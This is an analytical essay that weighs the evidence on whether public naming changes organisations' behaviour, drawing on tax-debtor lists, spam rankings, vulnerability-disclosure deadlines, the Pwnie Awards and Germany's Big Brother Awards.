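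The 3.2 percent is also less certain than the 8.5. Any company with enough money could have avoided the list by paying, so listed and unlisted companies were not comparable. Dwenger and Treber instead used the number of unlisted companies in the same region and industry that improved after the list was published to measure how much everyone had learned from it about the consequences of being on it. They then tested whether listed companies reduced their debts more in places where this measure was high. The method is ingenious but relies heavily on assumptions.

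Dwenger and Treber describe an American experiment that found a similar limit. Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Ugo Troiano wrote to people already on public lists of tax debtors and told some of them that other households in the area were getting the same letter. This made people with debts under $2,500 more likely to pay enough to get off the list, but had no effect on people who owed more.

### Junk email from corporate networks

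Most spam comes from computers that criminals have infected, usually without their owners' knowledge. An organisation whose network sends a lot of spam probably has weak security, but the spam mostly bothers other people. If exposure hurts a company most when it has harmed the people and firms it does business with, naming should work less well against spam.

In May 2011 a University of Texas at Austin team that included the economist Andrew Whinston launched SpamRankings.net, which published a monthly list of the ten networks in a country that sent the most spam. The data came from blocklists, whose operators set traps to catch junk email. The university's launch notice, *Ranking Seeks to Protect Internet Users from Data Theft* (2011), also gave separate rankings for health care, with the hospital group Cedars-Sinai ranked first in the United States.

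The security chief at one medical centre told the researchers that, after the centre came first in the ranking, staff found that one user's account had sent thousands of spam messages. They asked her to change her password, and the spam stopped at once. The next month they found another such account. The security chief wrote that the ranking gave the centre "additional impetus to make sure we 'stay clean'".

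For *Improving Internet Security Through Information Disclosure* (2013), Tang, Linden and colleagues published spam rankings for the United States, Canada, Belgium and Turkey. They paired each with a country of roughly similar population and spam volume whose rankings they did not publish, and followed 1,718 networks until January 2012. Spam fell in all eight countries, probably in part because Microsoft and others shut down Rustock, the largest known network of infected computers, in 2011.

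| Country with published rankings | Fall in monthly spam | Matched country without | Fall in monthly spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 69% | Indonesia | 50% |
| Canada | 49% | Malaysia | 42% |
| Belgium | 56% | Netherlands | 71% |
| Turkey | 45% | Iran | 20% |

Tang and colleagues estimated that the rankings reduced spam by 15.9 percent, after adjusting for each network's size and how much spam it had sent before.

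The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The study compared only four pairs of countries, and in one pair the country without a published ranking did better. The researchers picked countries where they could attract publicity rather than choosing at random. Networks in those countries were already sending about half as much spam as networks in the others, and adjusting for this and for network size cut the estimated effect by more than four fifths. An alternative version of the analysis that used the logarithm of spam volume implies a fall of more than 90 percent, which is hard to believe.

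### Private warnings and public ones

The medical centre might have changed those passwords if somebody had emailed it privately. Publishing a ranking both alerts a company to a problem and exposes the problem to others, so an experiment has to separate the two effects.

He, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations’ Outbound Spam Volume*, tested public disclosure of spam volume in a randomised trial of 7,919 American organisations. According to Brooks, in *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, they sorted the organisations into groups of three, matched by industry and size. One organisation in each group received nothing. Another received a private email giving its spam volume, some of the offending addresses and its rank among its peers. The third received a similar email and learned that anyone could look up its figures on a public website.

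Over the next six months, the organisations that received private reports did not reduce their spam compared with those that received no report. Public reports made no difference to small senders, but the worst quarter of senders cut their spam by a third. Companies in technology and in services such as banking, hospitals and universities responded most. Both kinds of report contained much the same information, so the difference must come from publicity, or at least the expectation of it. The evidence is weaker because the effect appeared only among large senders, and a researcher who looks at enough subgroups will eventually find one that seems to respond by chance. Still, it is plausible that organisations with a serious problem would respond most.

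*Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) also suggests that private warnings do little. The researchers checked the security of 129 organisations from outside, and in March 2026 they sent 40 of them private reports on their flaws. Eight months later, the 129 had fixed about half of their serious flaws, and the 40 recipients had fixed no more than the others. With so few recipients, the study could have missed a modest effect. Anyone who had looked only at the recipients would have seen about half of their serious flaws fixed and might well have credited the reports.

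Zhuang, Choi and colleagues ran a further trial on 1,262 firms in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Macau (*Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, 2020). In 2017 they emailed a randomly chosen half of the firms three times, two months apart, with each firm's security record and its rank among its peers, and published the records on a website. By one blocklist's count, these firms sent about 13 percent less spam than the others, and those that had a spam problem beforehand cut it by roughly 35 percent. Another blocklist, which caught less spam, showed no clear change across all firms. The first two emails reduced spam, but the third had little effect.

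Every firm that got an email in this trial also had its record published, so we cannot tell which of the two mattered. The researchers note that the emails may have reached only technical staff, while customers and investors never heard of the website.

### Organisations on the list and off it

Tang and Whinston (2020), in *Do Reputational Sanctions Deter Negligence in Information Security Management*, tested whether publishing a top-ten list in four countries affected only the organisations on it. Unlisted organisations in those countries also reduced their spam more than organisations in similar countries without a list, so there was some general deterrence, but listed organisations reduced it most. They attribute the change among unlisted organisations mainly to greater awareness of security, and among listed ones mainly to concern for their reputation.

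Part of the difference may be regression to the mean, since organisations often enter the worst ten because of a burst of infections that would probably have subsided anyway. Still, the contrast with Slovenia makes sense, because a network manager whose company is listed can often fix the problem in an afternoon, whereas a company that has run out of cash cannot pay its taxes even if its owners are embarrassed. Organisations lower in the top ten also responded more than those near the top, perhaps because a small improvement was enough to get them off the list.

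### When the worst offender makes the others look good

In the original four countries, Tang and colleagues found that the more spam a country's worst network sent, the less the other networks there improved. The volume sent by the network in tenth place made no difference. The researchers explain this with social comparison theory, the idea that people judge themselves by looking at others. If the worst offender is dreadful, a mediocre company can look at the list and feel respectable, so it has less reason to worry about its own position.

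A very bad worst network can weaken the effect of published rankings on other networks. This is a risk for anyone who publishes a list, but the measured weakening was small. The rankings reduced a typical network's messages by an estimated 24,600, and each extra million messages a month from the worst network shrank that reduction by about 200. Turkey's worst network sent about five million messages a month on average, which would have weakened the effect by only about 4 percent.

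Comparison may not be the right explanation. Infections spread in waves, and a wave that makes the worst network worse will also hit its neighbours. Their spam would rise together even if nobody looked at the list. The finding also comes from only four countries over a few months.

In Slovenia, Dwenger and Treber looked for a related problem: a list of many tax debtors might teach honest taxpayers that not paying is normal, and lead them to stop paying on time. Honest taxpayers kept paying on time, perhaps because they already knew exactly what they owed and when, while nobody had told network managers how much spam was acceptable. If so, a publisher could reduce the risk by printing a typical or acceptable level next to the worst one.

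### What the three have in common

All three lists concerned a fault that somebody could count. OSHA added up fines, the Slovenian tax office counted euros and days, and the Texas researchers counted messages. Companies could therefore see how to stay off the list, though some may have done only what that required, as the 207 Slovenian companies seem to have. The lists are alike partly because a controlled study needs the same measurement for named and unnamed companies, before and after, and such records exist for few kinds of misconduct. Lists of vaguer faults might work just as well, but that would be much harder to test.

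The publishers were also credible. Two were government agencies using their own enforcement records, and the third was a university using data from independent blocklists. A company could call the list unfair, but it could hardly deny the fine or the debt. None of the publishers used ridicule. OSHA's press releases were stern, and the other two publishers released little more than names and amounts. A mock award depends on a jury's opinion and a joke, so these results provide little evidence about whether one would work.

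The third shared feature is an audience that could act. Press releases had no effect where workers lacked strong unions to help them use the news. Private reports about spam, which had no outside audience, also had no effect.

It is less clear who had leverage over the big spammers, since the people who receive spam are mostly third parties. One answer is that spam is also a warning to counterparties, because a bank that cannot keep criminals off its computers may not keep them out of its customers' accounts. The Asian trial's results on phishing sites, which are fake web pages that trick visitors into giving away passwords, support this reading. Across all firms, the emails and the website had no effect on how many of these sites the firms hosted. Ordinary firms improved slightly, but companies that sell web hosting or internet access did not. A hosting company is paid by the person running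 the fake page and usually has no relationship with the victims.

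## Do public disclosure and the Pwnie Awards make software companies fix security flaws?

Public disclosure deadlines probably make software companies fix security flaws faster, though the best-known statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. For years, security researchers have reported flaws privately to the vendor (the company that makes the software) and told it when they will publish. Slovenia used the same kind of threat against companies that owed tax, and they paid the most when they knew a list of debtors was coming but were not yet on it. The Pwnie Awards come later, after a vendor has handled a flaw badly, and there is little sign that winning one has changed a company's conduct.

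### How a flaw becomes public

A researcher who finds a flaw usually sends the vendor a technical description, often with code that demonstrates the attack. The vendor confirms the flaw, then writes, tests and releases a patch. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher stays silent until the vendor is ready. Under full disclosure, the researcher publishes everything immediately, without telling the vendor first. A deadline policy is a compromise in which the researcher stays silent for a fixed period, then publishes whether or not a patch exists. A zero-day is a flaw that becomes known before the vendor has had any time to fix it.

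Publishing a flaw puts pressure on the vendor to fix it. Engineers' time is expensive, and an unfixed flaw does the vendor little harm while nobody else knows about it, since customers cannot complain. Once customers hear of the flaw, they know that they are at risk and whom to blame. Because they do business with the vendor, it has more to fear from them than a spam-sending network has from the strangers who receive its junk mail. Even so, a company that runs entirely on Windows cannot easily leave Microsoft.

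The same details also help attackers. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study of 473 exploited flaws, conducted by the security company Kenna and the Cyentia Institute. For about a third of the flaws, somebody published attack code before a patch existed, which gave attackers an average head start of 47 days. Customers' security teams also took longer than usual to install the patches for these flaws. These results concern how quickly customers install patches, not how quickly vendors write them. The sample included only flaws that attackers had used, so it can't be used to estimate how often early publication does no harm. Published code may also help defenders notice attacks they would otherwise have missed, which would make the head start look longer than it was.

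### Does publication bring the patch sooner?

The standard study is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), which combined records from SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws, with records from CERT/CC, an American centre that passes researchers' reports on to vendors. Vendors were 137 percent more likely to patch a flaw after disclosure, and instant disclosure brought the patch almost 29 days sooner. In the team's 2010 version, disclosure made a patch about two and a half times as likely at any given moment.

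"At any given moment" refers to a quantity that statisticians call the hazard:

hazard = chance that the vendor releases a patch today, if it has not already done so

If vendors had a 1 percent chance each day of patching an unpatched secret flaw, they would patch half of such flaws within about 69 days. If publication raised that daily chance to 2.5 percent, they would patch half within about 27 days.

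Arora and colleagues also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster and responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. CERT/CC had good contacts at the vendors and added its own analysis, so some of the speed that people credit to publicity may come from a trusted intermediary.

The team released its data, which covered 2001 to 2003. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code, reanalyzed it. In the raw figures, vendors patched privately reported flaws sooner than published ones, the opposite of what Arora and colleagues concluded. The blogger suggested that researchers tend to keep the most dangerous flaws private and that vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, the blogger concluded that privately reported flaws took 35 percent longer to patch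 on average, or 63 percent longer in a revised model. That would support the original study, although the model explained little of the variation in patch times.

But the blogger appears to have read the result backwards. The model estimates the hazard, the rate at which flaws get patched, so a positive coefficient means a faster patch. Severe flaws and open-source software both have positive coefficients, and Arora and colleagues found that vendors patched both faster. The coefficient for private reports is also positive. For a flaw of average severity, the coefficients imply that private reports led to patches at about 2.8 times the rate of published flaws in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003, so publication was associated with faster patching only in 2003.

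The reanalysis therefore casts more doubt on the original finding than its author realised, though it does not overturn it. If a vendor patches a flaw quickly, nobody can publish it unpatched, so the published group may contain more slow cases to begin with. Researchers may also publish because a vendor is slow to patch. Both effects would make publication look less useful than it is, and adjusting for them differently could easily change the answer. Vendors also handled flaws very differently 25 years ago, before most of them paid researchers for reports.

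### Deadlines at Google Project Zero

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. For more than a decade, Google's researchers had let vendors decide when to publish. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to the team's guide to its policy (Google Project Zero, 2019, last updated July 2025).

Google's Project Zero now gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor releases a patch in time, the team publishes the details 30 days later, so that users have a chance to install it. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline. A vendor can get a 14-day extension if it commits to releasing a patch within that time. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days. When a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, the team publishes it along with its own assessment of the refusal. It has made very few exceptions.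 The longest was 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of processors. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* reports that in 2018 the team published a flaw in Microsoft's Edge browser after the company missed the 90-day deadline.

From February 2015, when the extension became available, to July 2025, the team counted 1,927 flaws with a deadline. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them, or 85 percent, within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. The team published the other 60 while they were still unpatched. It also reports that one vendor became 40 percent faster at responding over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

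These are the team's own figures, and there is no comparison group of flaws that it reported without a deadline. Patching may have become faster everywhere in those years. Still, about one fix in eight arrived in the two weeks after the deadline, when the vendor knew which day the details would come out, and that is hard to explain without the deadline. Part of the gain may also have come from slower fixes for flaws that other researchers reported, since the team says some vendors put its reports ahead of those without a deadline.

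Project Zero responds to the charge that it helps attackers by arguing that its reports usually describe only one step of an attack that needs several. It adds that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find another flaw anyway, and that the patch usually follows soon after a missed deadline. This argument is reasonable for a team that has published 95 unpatched flaws out of 2,131 in its whole history, but it would not justify publishing a complete attack without warning.

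In July 2025 Tim Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero names vendors much earlier. About a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor, the product and the deadline, without technical details. The aim was to get patches through the supply chain faster. A chip maker may send its patch to a phone maker, for example, but phone owners stay exposed until the phone maker passes it on. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) wrote that he had "mixed feelings" about the change.

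Google Project Zero's public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, listed 57 resolved reports from 2026 in its update of 3 November. The median fix took 42 days, and only three took more than 90. Microsoft fixed its two flaws in 8 and 19 days. Another six flaws were overdue, the oldest dating from 17 March. Five of the six were in Google's own Android software and Pixel phones, so the tracker is hard to dismiss as an attack on competitors. However, it can't be used to test whether early naming speeds up fixes, because the team names the vendor in every case.

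### The Pwnie Awards

The Pwnie Awards began in 2007 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Winners receive a toy pony painted gold because "Pwnie", from "pwn", hacker slang for taking control of a computer, sounds like "pony". In *Pwnie Awards 2008*, organiser Alexander Sotirov (2008) invited nominations in nine categories for the second ceremony. According to John Sawyer, who covered the 2009 ceremony for the trade publication Dark Reading, a presenter said, "First we reward for great work, then we shame."

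Anyone can nominate a candidate through an online form, according to the Pwnie Awards' *Pwnies Nominations*. In 2008 the organisers cut 134 submissions to 37 nominees, according to Softpedia's *The final nominations have been released to the public* (2008). More recently they have announced three finalists in each category, for events between 1 July and the following 30 June, and a panel of hackers and researchers has voted on the winner. Vendors and regulators have no formal say. In 2009, judges who had been nominated disqualified themselves.

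The Pwnie Award for "lamest vendor response" goes to the vendor that mishandled a flaw "most spectacularly", according to eWeek's *Hackers Celebrate Security Exploits, Failures, Successes at 2011 Pwnie Awards* (2011). The judges mock how a company behaved after it learned of a problem, since every company ships software with flaws. The security company RSA won in 2011 for playing down a massive data breach. A separate prize, "most epic fail", is for the failure itself, and Meta won it in 2026 over its AI chatbot.

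Linux, an operating system that volunteers and many companies maintain, won the Pwnie Award for "lamest vendor response" in 2009. The judges objected that its developers kept assuming that a certain kind of memory flaw could only crash a computer, when an attacker might use it to take control. The Pwnie Awards nominated Linux in the same category in 2025 over its handling of another memory flaw. One repeat nomination after 16 years is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest lasting reform.

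### Four winners

**Bitfi** sold a cryptocurrency wallet that it advertised as "unhackable", with a $250,000 bounty for anyone who could break it under strict conditions. In the summer of 2018, researchers recovered users' secret keys from the device's memory. Bitfi responded with a veiled threat on Twitter, and a marketer working with the company abused one of the researchers. Bitfi won its Pwnie Award on 8 August. The next day, Ken Munro (2018) wrote in *Bitfi research receives Pwnie Award for 'lamest vendor response'* that the company had already become "much more constructive" on social media. Munro's firm had led the research, so his praise of Bitfi is more credible than his criticism. But the change of tone followed days of public ridicule from security professionals, and the award was at most the last part of that ridicule. Bitfi stopped calling the wallet unhackable at the end of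 August, after researchers had demonstrated another attack, which explains that change better than the award does.

**Threema**, a Swiss messaging company, won the 2023 Pwnie Award for Lamest Vendor Response for how it responded to academics in Zurich who had found weaknesses in its encryption. The academics told the company in October 2022, and it brought in a new protocol before they published in January 2023. The judges objected to a blog post in which Threema belittled the research, and wrote "Punching down is always lame, Threema" in the Pwnie Awards' *The 2023 Pwnie Winner For Lamest Vendor Response*. The private report and the coming publication can explain the technical fix. The prize could only have changed how the company talks to researchers, and nobody tracks that.

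**Xiaomi**, the Chinese phone maker, won a Pwnie Award in 2024 for its conduct around Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers win money for breaking into popular devices. It shut down parts of its infrastructure, including its international app store, to make its phones harder to attack during the contest, according to heise online's *Most Epic Fail*. The contest's organiser, the Zero Day Initiative, buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. It told Xiaomi about a flaw in the app store in November 2023. Xiaomi fixed the flaw and promised to assign it a number in CVE, the public catalogue that security teams use to track flaws, but "never followed through", according to the Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Xiaomi Pro 13 GetApps integral-dialog-page Cross-Site Scripting Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2024). The number would mostly have helped people outside the company.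 All of this happened before the August award ceremony.

**Microsoft** had the longest dispute. On 2 April 2026 a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published a zero-day in Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, with code to exploit it. The researcher published five more flaws by late May, and attackers used at least three of the six. Microsoft disabled the researcher's accounts on its reporting portal and on GitHub, the code-sharing site it owns. In *A shared responsibility* (27 May 2026), Microsoft said that its Digital Crimes Unit would continue "bringing cases against these actors and those that enable their criminal activity". The post did not name Nightmare Eclipse, but researchers read "those that enable" as a threat.

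Microsoft retreated on 1 June, about two months before the award, so the award could not have been the cause. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash* (2026) reports that the company's new statement left room to work with the police when somebody breaks the law and harms customers. The backlash is the most likely cause of the retreat. The researcher Florian Roth conceded that Nightmare Eclipse might have been unreasonable, but thought Microsoft had "badly misjudged this situation".

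The award did not end the dispute either. Days after the ceremony, Nightmare Eclipse published another Windows flaw, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's nemesis returns*, and on 8 September published a flaw that bypassed its patch. That month the researcher identified himself as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former member of the Microsoft team that handles flaw reports. By his account, summarised in *Windows Zero-Days* (Burnel, 2026), Microsoft dismissed him in 2024 without explaining what he had done, and he lost almost entirely in a German labour court. He described the releases as a protest against his dismissal. *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity* (Kovacs, 2026) reported another exploit on 22 September. If Naceri's account is right, much of the quarrel was an employment dispute, and treating outside researchers more politely would not have settled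 it.

Other researchers had made more specific criticisms of Microsoft for several years before the joke prize. In 2023 the head of the security company Tenable accused it of failing to inform customers about a flaw that went unpatched for months, and a year later the Zero Day Initiative criticised it for failing to acknowledge a report, according to The Record's *Microsoft calls zero day releases never justifiable as researcher threatens more*.

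### What the award can plausibly do

In all four cases, the company had already fixed the flaw, softened its tone or withdrawn the threat when it won the award, or it changed later for a more obvious reason. The award probably has more influence as one of the ways security researchers remind each other, and the vendors that employ them, how a decent company treats someone who reports a flaw.

Vendors have practical reasons to care, because they hire from this community and depend on its members to report flaws to them instead of selling them or keeping quiet. Microsoft says it works with hundreds of outside researchers every year. According to The Stack's *Microsoft looks to turn down temperature amid ongoing Nightmare Eclypse spat*, Nightmare Eclipse wrote after the May post that several researchers had handed over flaws for free. Microsoft might otherwise have paid for some of those reports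 and fixed the flaws quietly. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in disclosure policy, warned at the time that threats from vendors make researchers more likely to tell nobody about flaws, which she considers far worse than publishing a zero-day.

The Pwnies' mock prizes carry some weight because the same jury also awards serious ones. In a post that Cimpanu reproduced, a researcher who won two Pwnies in 2026 called the Pwnie probably the award that had motivated them most. A vendor's engineer who hopes to win one has reason to mind when the jury mocks their employer, and may argue against the next threatening letter before the lawyers send it. Tracking only the companies that win mock prizes would miss any such effect, because it would occur at other vendors, which would decide not to send letters.

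The weak point of the Pwnie Awards is that executives can ignore them. Nobody accepted an award in person until the second year, according to Hackaday's *Black Hat 2008 Pwnie Award Ceremony* (2008), and absence is still common. In 2024, however, CrowdStrike's president collected the "most epic fail" award himself, a few weeks after a faulty update from his company crashed Windows computers around the world. The Zero Day Initiative has also tried praise. Its *Introducing the Vanguard Awards* named Adobe as the vendor with the best security advisories of 2024. Praise gives other vendors an example to copy, and a company is more likely to tell its own staff about praise than about criticism.

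Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of the Pwnies' effect. One would be difficult because the category has only one winner a year, and that winner would probably improve somewhat anyway through regression to the mean. The fairest test might be to compare how quickly the winner and the two losing finalists answer researchers over the following years. That comparison would not have been possible in 2026, when all three nominations were for Microsoft.

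## Do mock awards for privacy violations and bad products change the winners?

Companies have sometimes changed soon after winning a mock award, but in the well-documented cases, something else explains most of the change. The Pwnie Awards mainly reach security professionals. The Big Brother Awards, for privacy violations, and consumer prizes for bad products address ordinary customers and voters, who have more ways to hurt a winner. We might therefore expect the privacy and consumer awards to achieve more, and their organisers believe they do.

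### How the Big Brother Awards work

The campaign group Privacy International started the Big Brother Awards in Britain in 1998 and named them after the dictator in George Orwell's *1984*. The German association Digitalcourage, formerly FoeBuD, has run its own edition since 2000. The organisers count 19 countries that have held the awards, of which three are still active according to *Résultats des Big Brother Awards Allemagne 2026* (anubis, 2026), a post on a French site for Linux users.

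Anyone can nominate a company, an authority or a person by giving only a name and a reason, and tips can be anonymous, according to BigBrotherAwards' *Nominate*. A jury then picks the winners. The Czech jury chose the 2025 winners from about 60 public nominations, according to *Czech Big Brother Awards 2025* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups.

The German jury had five members in 2026. BigBrotherAwards describes them as a lawyer who sues over privacy violations, a former state data protection commissioner, a software developer from the Chaos Computer Club (a large hacker association), a co-founder of Digitalcourage, and a political scientist who advises the Greens in the European Parliament. They know the subject well, but most are also campaigners, so a winner can dismiss their verdict more easily than a regulator's.

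For each prize, a member of the jury gives a mock speech of praise, which the organisers publish with its sources. One such speech, *Digitalisation (2020)* (Simon, 2020), has 27 footnotes and ends with the winner's postal address, phone number and email, so readers can check the accusation and know where to complain.

The winners are often not companies. According to BigBrotherAwards (2026), the latest German winners included the interior minister, the European Commission, a regional Protestant church and two optician chains. Deutsche Telekom won a "preventive" award for planning to merge with its American subsidiary, which could bring phone calls within Germany under American surveillance law. A preventive prize makes sense given the Slovenian tax study, in which companies responded mostly to the threat of being named. However, Telekom has many other reasons to go ahead with the merger or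 drop it.

### The H&M fine

The BigBrotherAwards organisers' most impressive claim is about the fashion retailer H&M, which was fined 35 million euros two weeks after their September 2020 ceremony. They list the fine among the awards' effects, under the heading "BigBrotherAwards work", but do not claim that the award caused it.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner had begun investigating almost a year earlier. Since at least 2014, managers at H&M's customer service centre in Nuremberg had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs, and up to 50 other managers could read some of them. In October 2019 a configuration error opened the files to the whole company for several hours. The commissioner learned of this from press reports, ordered H&M to freeze the network drive, and then obtained about 60 gigabytes of records and questioned witnesses. This account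 comes from the commissioner's own press release, republished by the European Data Protection Board as *Hamburg Commissioner Fines H&M 35.3 Million Euro for Data Protection Violations* (2020). By 28 January 2020, the trade press was reporting that the fine could reach 4 percent of H&M's global turnover (Snoeck, 2020, *H&M risks heavy fine in privacy case*).

The two-week gap is also a result of the pandemic, which delayed the ceremony. According to BigBrotherAwards' *Rescheduled, but still remembered*, the jury had already chosen H&M for a ceremony planned for April 2020. If the organisers had held it on time, the fine would have come more than five months later, and the two events would look much less connected.

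H&M had also started making amends. The award speech, BigBrotherAwards' *Hennes & Mauritz (H&M)* (2020), mentions that the company had apologised and planned to pay 2,500 euros to each person, and that the Nuremberg employees now had a works council. According to the commissioner, the discovery of the violations also led to other steps, including a new data protection coordinator and more publicity for whistleblower protection. On the day H&M announced the fine, it admitted shortcomings and said it had taken "forceful measures", according to Reuters' *Germany fines H&M 35 million euros for data protection breaches* (2020).

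The speech did add some information. The speaker, Peter Wedde, had met employees who showed him the notes kept about them. He reported that some staff had resigned and that the team leaders who did the spying would receive the same compensation as their victims. His account made H&M's clean-up look worse than it did in the commissioner's press release, which praised management for it.

The jury had picked a company that a regulator was already investigating, so a fine was likely whether or not H&M won anything.

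### Metro's customer cards

The retail group Metro is a better example of successful pressure. In April 2003 it opened a "Future Store" in Rheinberg to try out radio tags, small chips that send an identifying code to a nearby reader. That October it won a Big Brother Award. The award speech, BigBrotherAwards' *Metro AG*, is mostly a fictional diary of the next two years. In one entry a supermarket docks an employee's pay for spending too long in the toilet, and in another a man dreams that his fridge orders a pizza. The speech notes that retailers could put the chips in customer cards, but its author apparently did not know that Metro had already done so.

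The organisers found a chip in Metro's loyalty card in February 2004, when they tested the card with a reader after taking Katherine Albrecht, the founder of an American consumer group, around the store. According to FoeBuD, the application form, the brochures and the signs in the store had not mentioned the chip.

Metro gave in quickly. By 1 March it had announced that it would replace about 10,000 cards with ones that used bar codes. "With such an emotional debate going on, we said it's just not worth it," its spokesman said in *German chain kills RFID plan* (2004), a News.com report. He also told Computer Weekly (2004) that the company had switched "because of protests by some groups". Companies rarely admit this so plainly, and his statements are the best evidence in the German cases that public criticism changed a company's behavior.

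The prize deserves less credit than the discovery, because Metro kept the chips for four months after the award but dropped them within weeks of the test. The same association gave the award and ran the test, and choosing Metro as a winner may have given the association a reason to keep looking. In that case, the award influenced the campaigners, who then influenced the company.

Metro also gave up very little. It had used the chip to check customers' ages before showing them film trailers, which a bar code could do. eWeek's *Metro Group Beats Wal-Mart to RFID Punch* (2004) reported that Metro's plan to track stock with radio tags, involving about 100 suppliers and 250 stores, went ahead in November 2004. The award speech had called the tags "undeniably practical" in warehouses, so keeping them there does not make the change cosmetic. The speech's main demand was that shops destroy the tags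 when they sell the goods. It is unclear whether Metro met this demand. Progressive Grocer's *Metro Drops RFID Loyalty Card Trial* reported that the company would also take tags off products such as shampoo and cream cheese, but Computer Weekly and News.com mentioned only the cards.

### Microsoft 365 in Baden-Württemberg's schools

In the third case, the jury gave a 2020 prize to Susanne Eisenmann, education minister of the state of Baden-Württemberg, for planning to build Microsoft 365, an online package of office software, into the state's platform for schools. The organisers claim to have "unleashed broad resistance" and say the plan was then stopped.

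The state's data protection commissioner had been discussing the plan with the ministry for two years by then. Most of the dates below come from the commissioner's own chronology, *Zeitlicher Ablauf der Begleitung zum Projekt MS 365 im Rahmen der Bildungsplattform* (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2021).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | The ministry first asks the commissioner whether schools could lawfully use the software |
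| December 2019 | The commissioner tells the ministry that the software must not send usage data to Microsoft |
| 3 July 2020 | The commissioner delivers an opinion on the ministry's risk assessment |
| 20 July 2020 | The ministry replies that it still sees no high risk and wants a pilot |
| September 2020 | Eisenmann receives the award |
| 30 November 2020 | The ministry starts the pilot with selected schools |
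| 23 April 2021 | The commissioner sends the ministry a recommendation against using the tested version |

The award did not stop the pilot. On 1 October, about two weeks after the ceremony, the organisers complained in BigBrotherAwards' *Kultusministerin ignoriert die Kritik an MS 365-Einführung* (2020) that the minister was ignoring the criticism, although they thought the state parliament had listened.

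The pilot produced the evidence that ended the plan. The ministry and Microsoft had configured a special version of the software with the most worrying functions switched off where possible, and the commissioner's own laboratory measured what data it still sent. LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Bildungsplattform BW* (2021) reports that schools could not tell which personal data Microsoft processed or why, and that some of the transfers had no apparent legal basis. Pupils had to attend school, so they could not avoid the software. The commissioner rated the risk "unacceptably high".

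Politics may have contributed too. Eisenmann was her party's lead candidate in the March 2021 state election, which the party lost, and a new minister took over in May. The new minister could accept the advice more easily because the plan was not her own.

BigBrotherAwards' *Success Story* also exaggerates when it implies that the state banned the software from schools. In April 2022 the commissioner announced plans to contact about 40 schools and told schools to stop using the software by the next school year or prove that they could use it lawfully (LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *LfDI erwartet von Schulen, dass sie Schüler_innen bis zu den Sommerferien 2022* (2022)). The following month the ministry wrote to head teachers that it had accepted the advice for the state platform, but that a blanket ban was impossible. It had agreed with the commissioner that schools could keep using the software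 for the time being unless somebody complained about them. The letter, Kultusministerium Baden-Württemberg's *MS365 im Einsatz an öffentlichen Schulen in Baden-Württemberg* (2022), suggests that a complaint from one parent or teacher had more influence over a particular school than the jury did.

The regulator influenced the award at least as much as the award influenced the regulator. Simon's speech quoted the commissioner's doubts about the software and the ministry's risk assessment. The prize may still have brought those doubts to parents who would never have read an official opinion, and parents' complaints mattered later, but nobody has measured this effect.

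### Companies that win again

The organisers count it as a success that the supermarket chain Lidl, Deutsche Telekom and the railway company Deutsche Bahn all won prizes long before their big privacy scandals. This shows the jury has good judgement. But if the prizes had changed those companies, some of the scandals might never have happened.

Microsoft won a lifetime award in 2002 and another in 2018 for the usage data that Windows 10 sent it. In 2021, the commissioner in Baden-Württemberg objected to data flows from Microsoft 365, and Germany's data protection authorities jointly raised similar objections in late 2022. Microsoft then discussed them with the regulator in Hesse, which had opened a case against an organisation that used the software, according to Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2026).

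Facebook's record is similar. In *Communication (2011)*, Tangens attacked the "Like" button on other companies' websites because it reported visitors to Facebook even if they didn't click it. The Czech jury gave Meta, Facebook's parent company, its "Long-Term Snoop" prize for 2025 for a more advanced version of the same practice. Meta's tracking code is on about a fifth of the most-visited websites. The jury objected that Meta had found a way to link Android users' activity on those sites to their Facebook or Instagram accounts, even when they used an ad blocker.

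A likely reason is that Meta's paying customers are advertisers, who benefit from the tracking. Many of the people Meta tracks use its apps, but leaving would mean losing touch with friends. Meta also has a great deal of money at stake, which shaming would have to outweigh.

Repeat winners are still a biased sample, because juries choose large companies with many products, and a company that reforms after one prize doesn't win again. Microsoft and Meta show that the award doesn't restrain very large companies for long, but they are weaker evidence about smaller ones. The prize had little left to change at Volkswagen, another Czech winner for 2025. A subsidiary had left data on the movements of its electric cars on an open server, but the jury itself noted that the company had secured the data quickly and had not disputed the risks.

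In September 2026 the German jury tried a different target, giving its technology prize to Fielmann and Apollo Optik, the two leading chains of opticians, for selling Meta's camera glasses. The glasses let people film strangers without being noticed, and men have used them to record women in gyms and swimming pools. Scheibchen (2026), in *Fielmann und Apollo Optik erhalten „Überwachungs-Oscar“*, reports the jury's argument that the chains had turned a gadget for geeks into something people could try on in any German shopping street.

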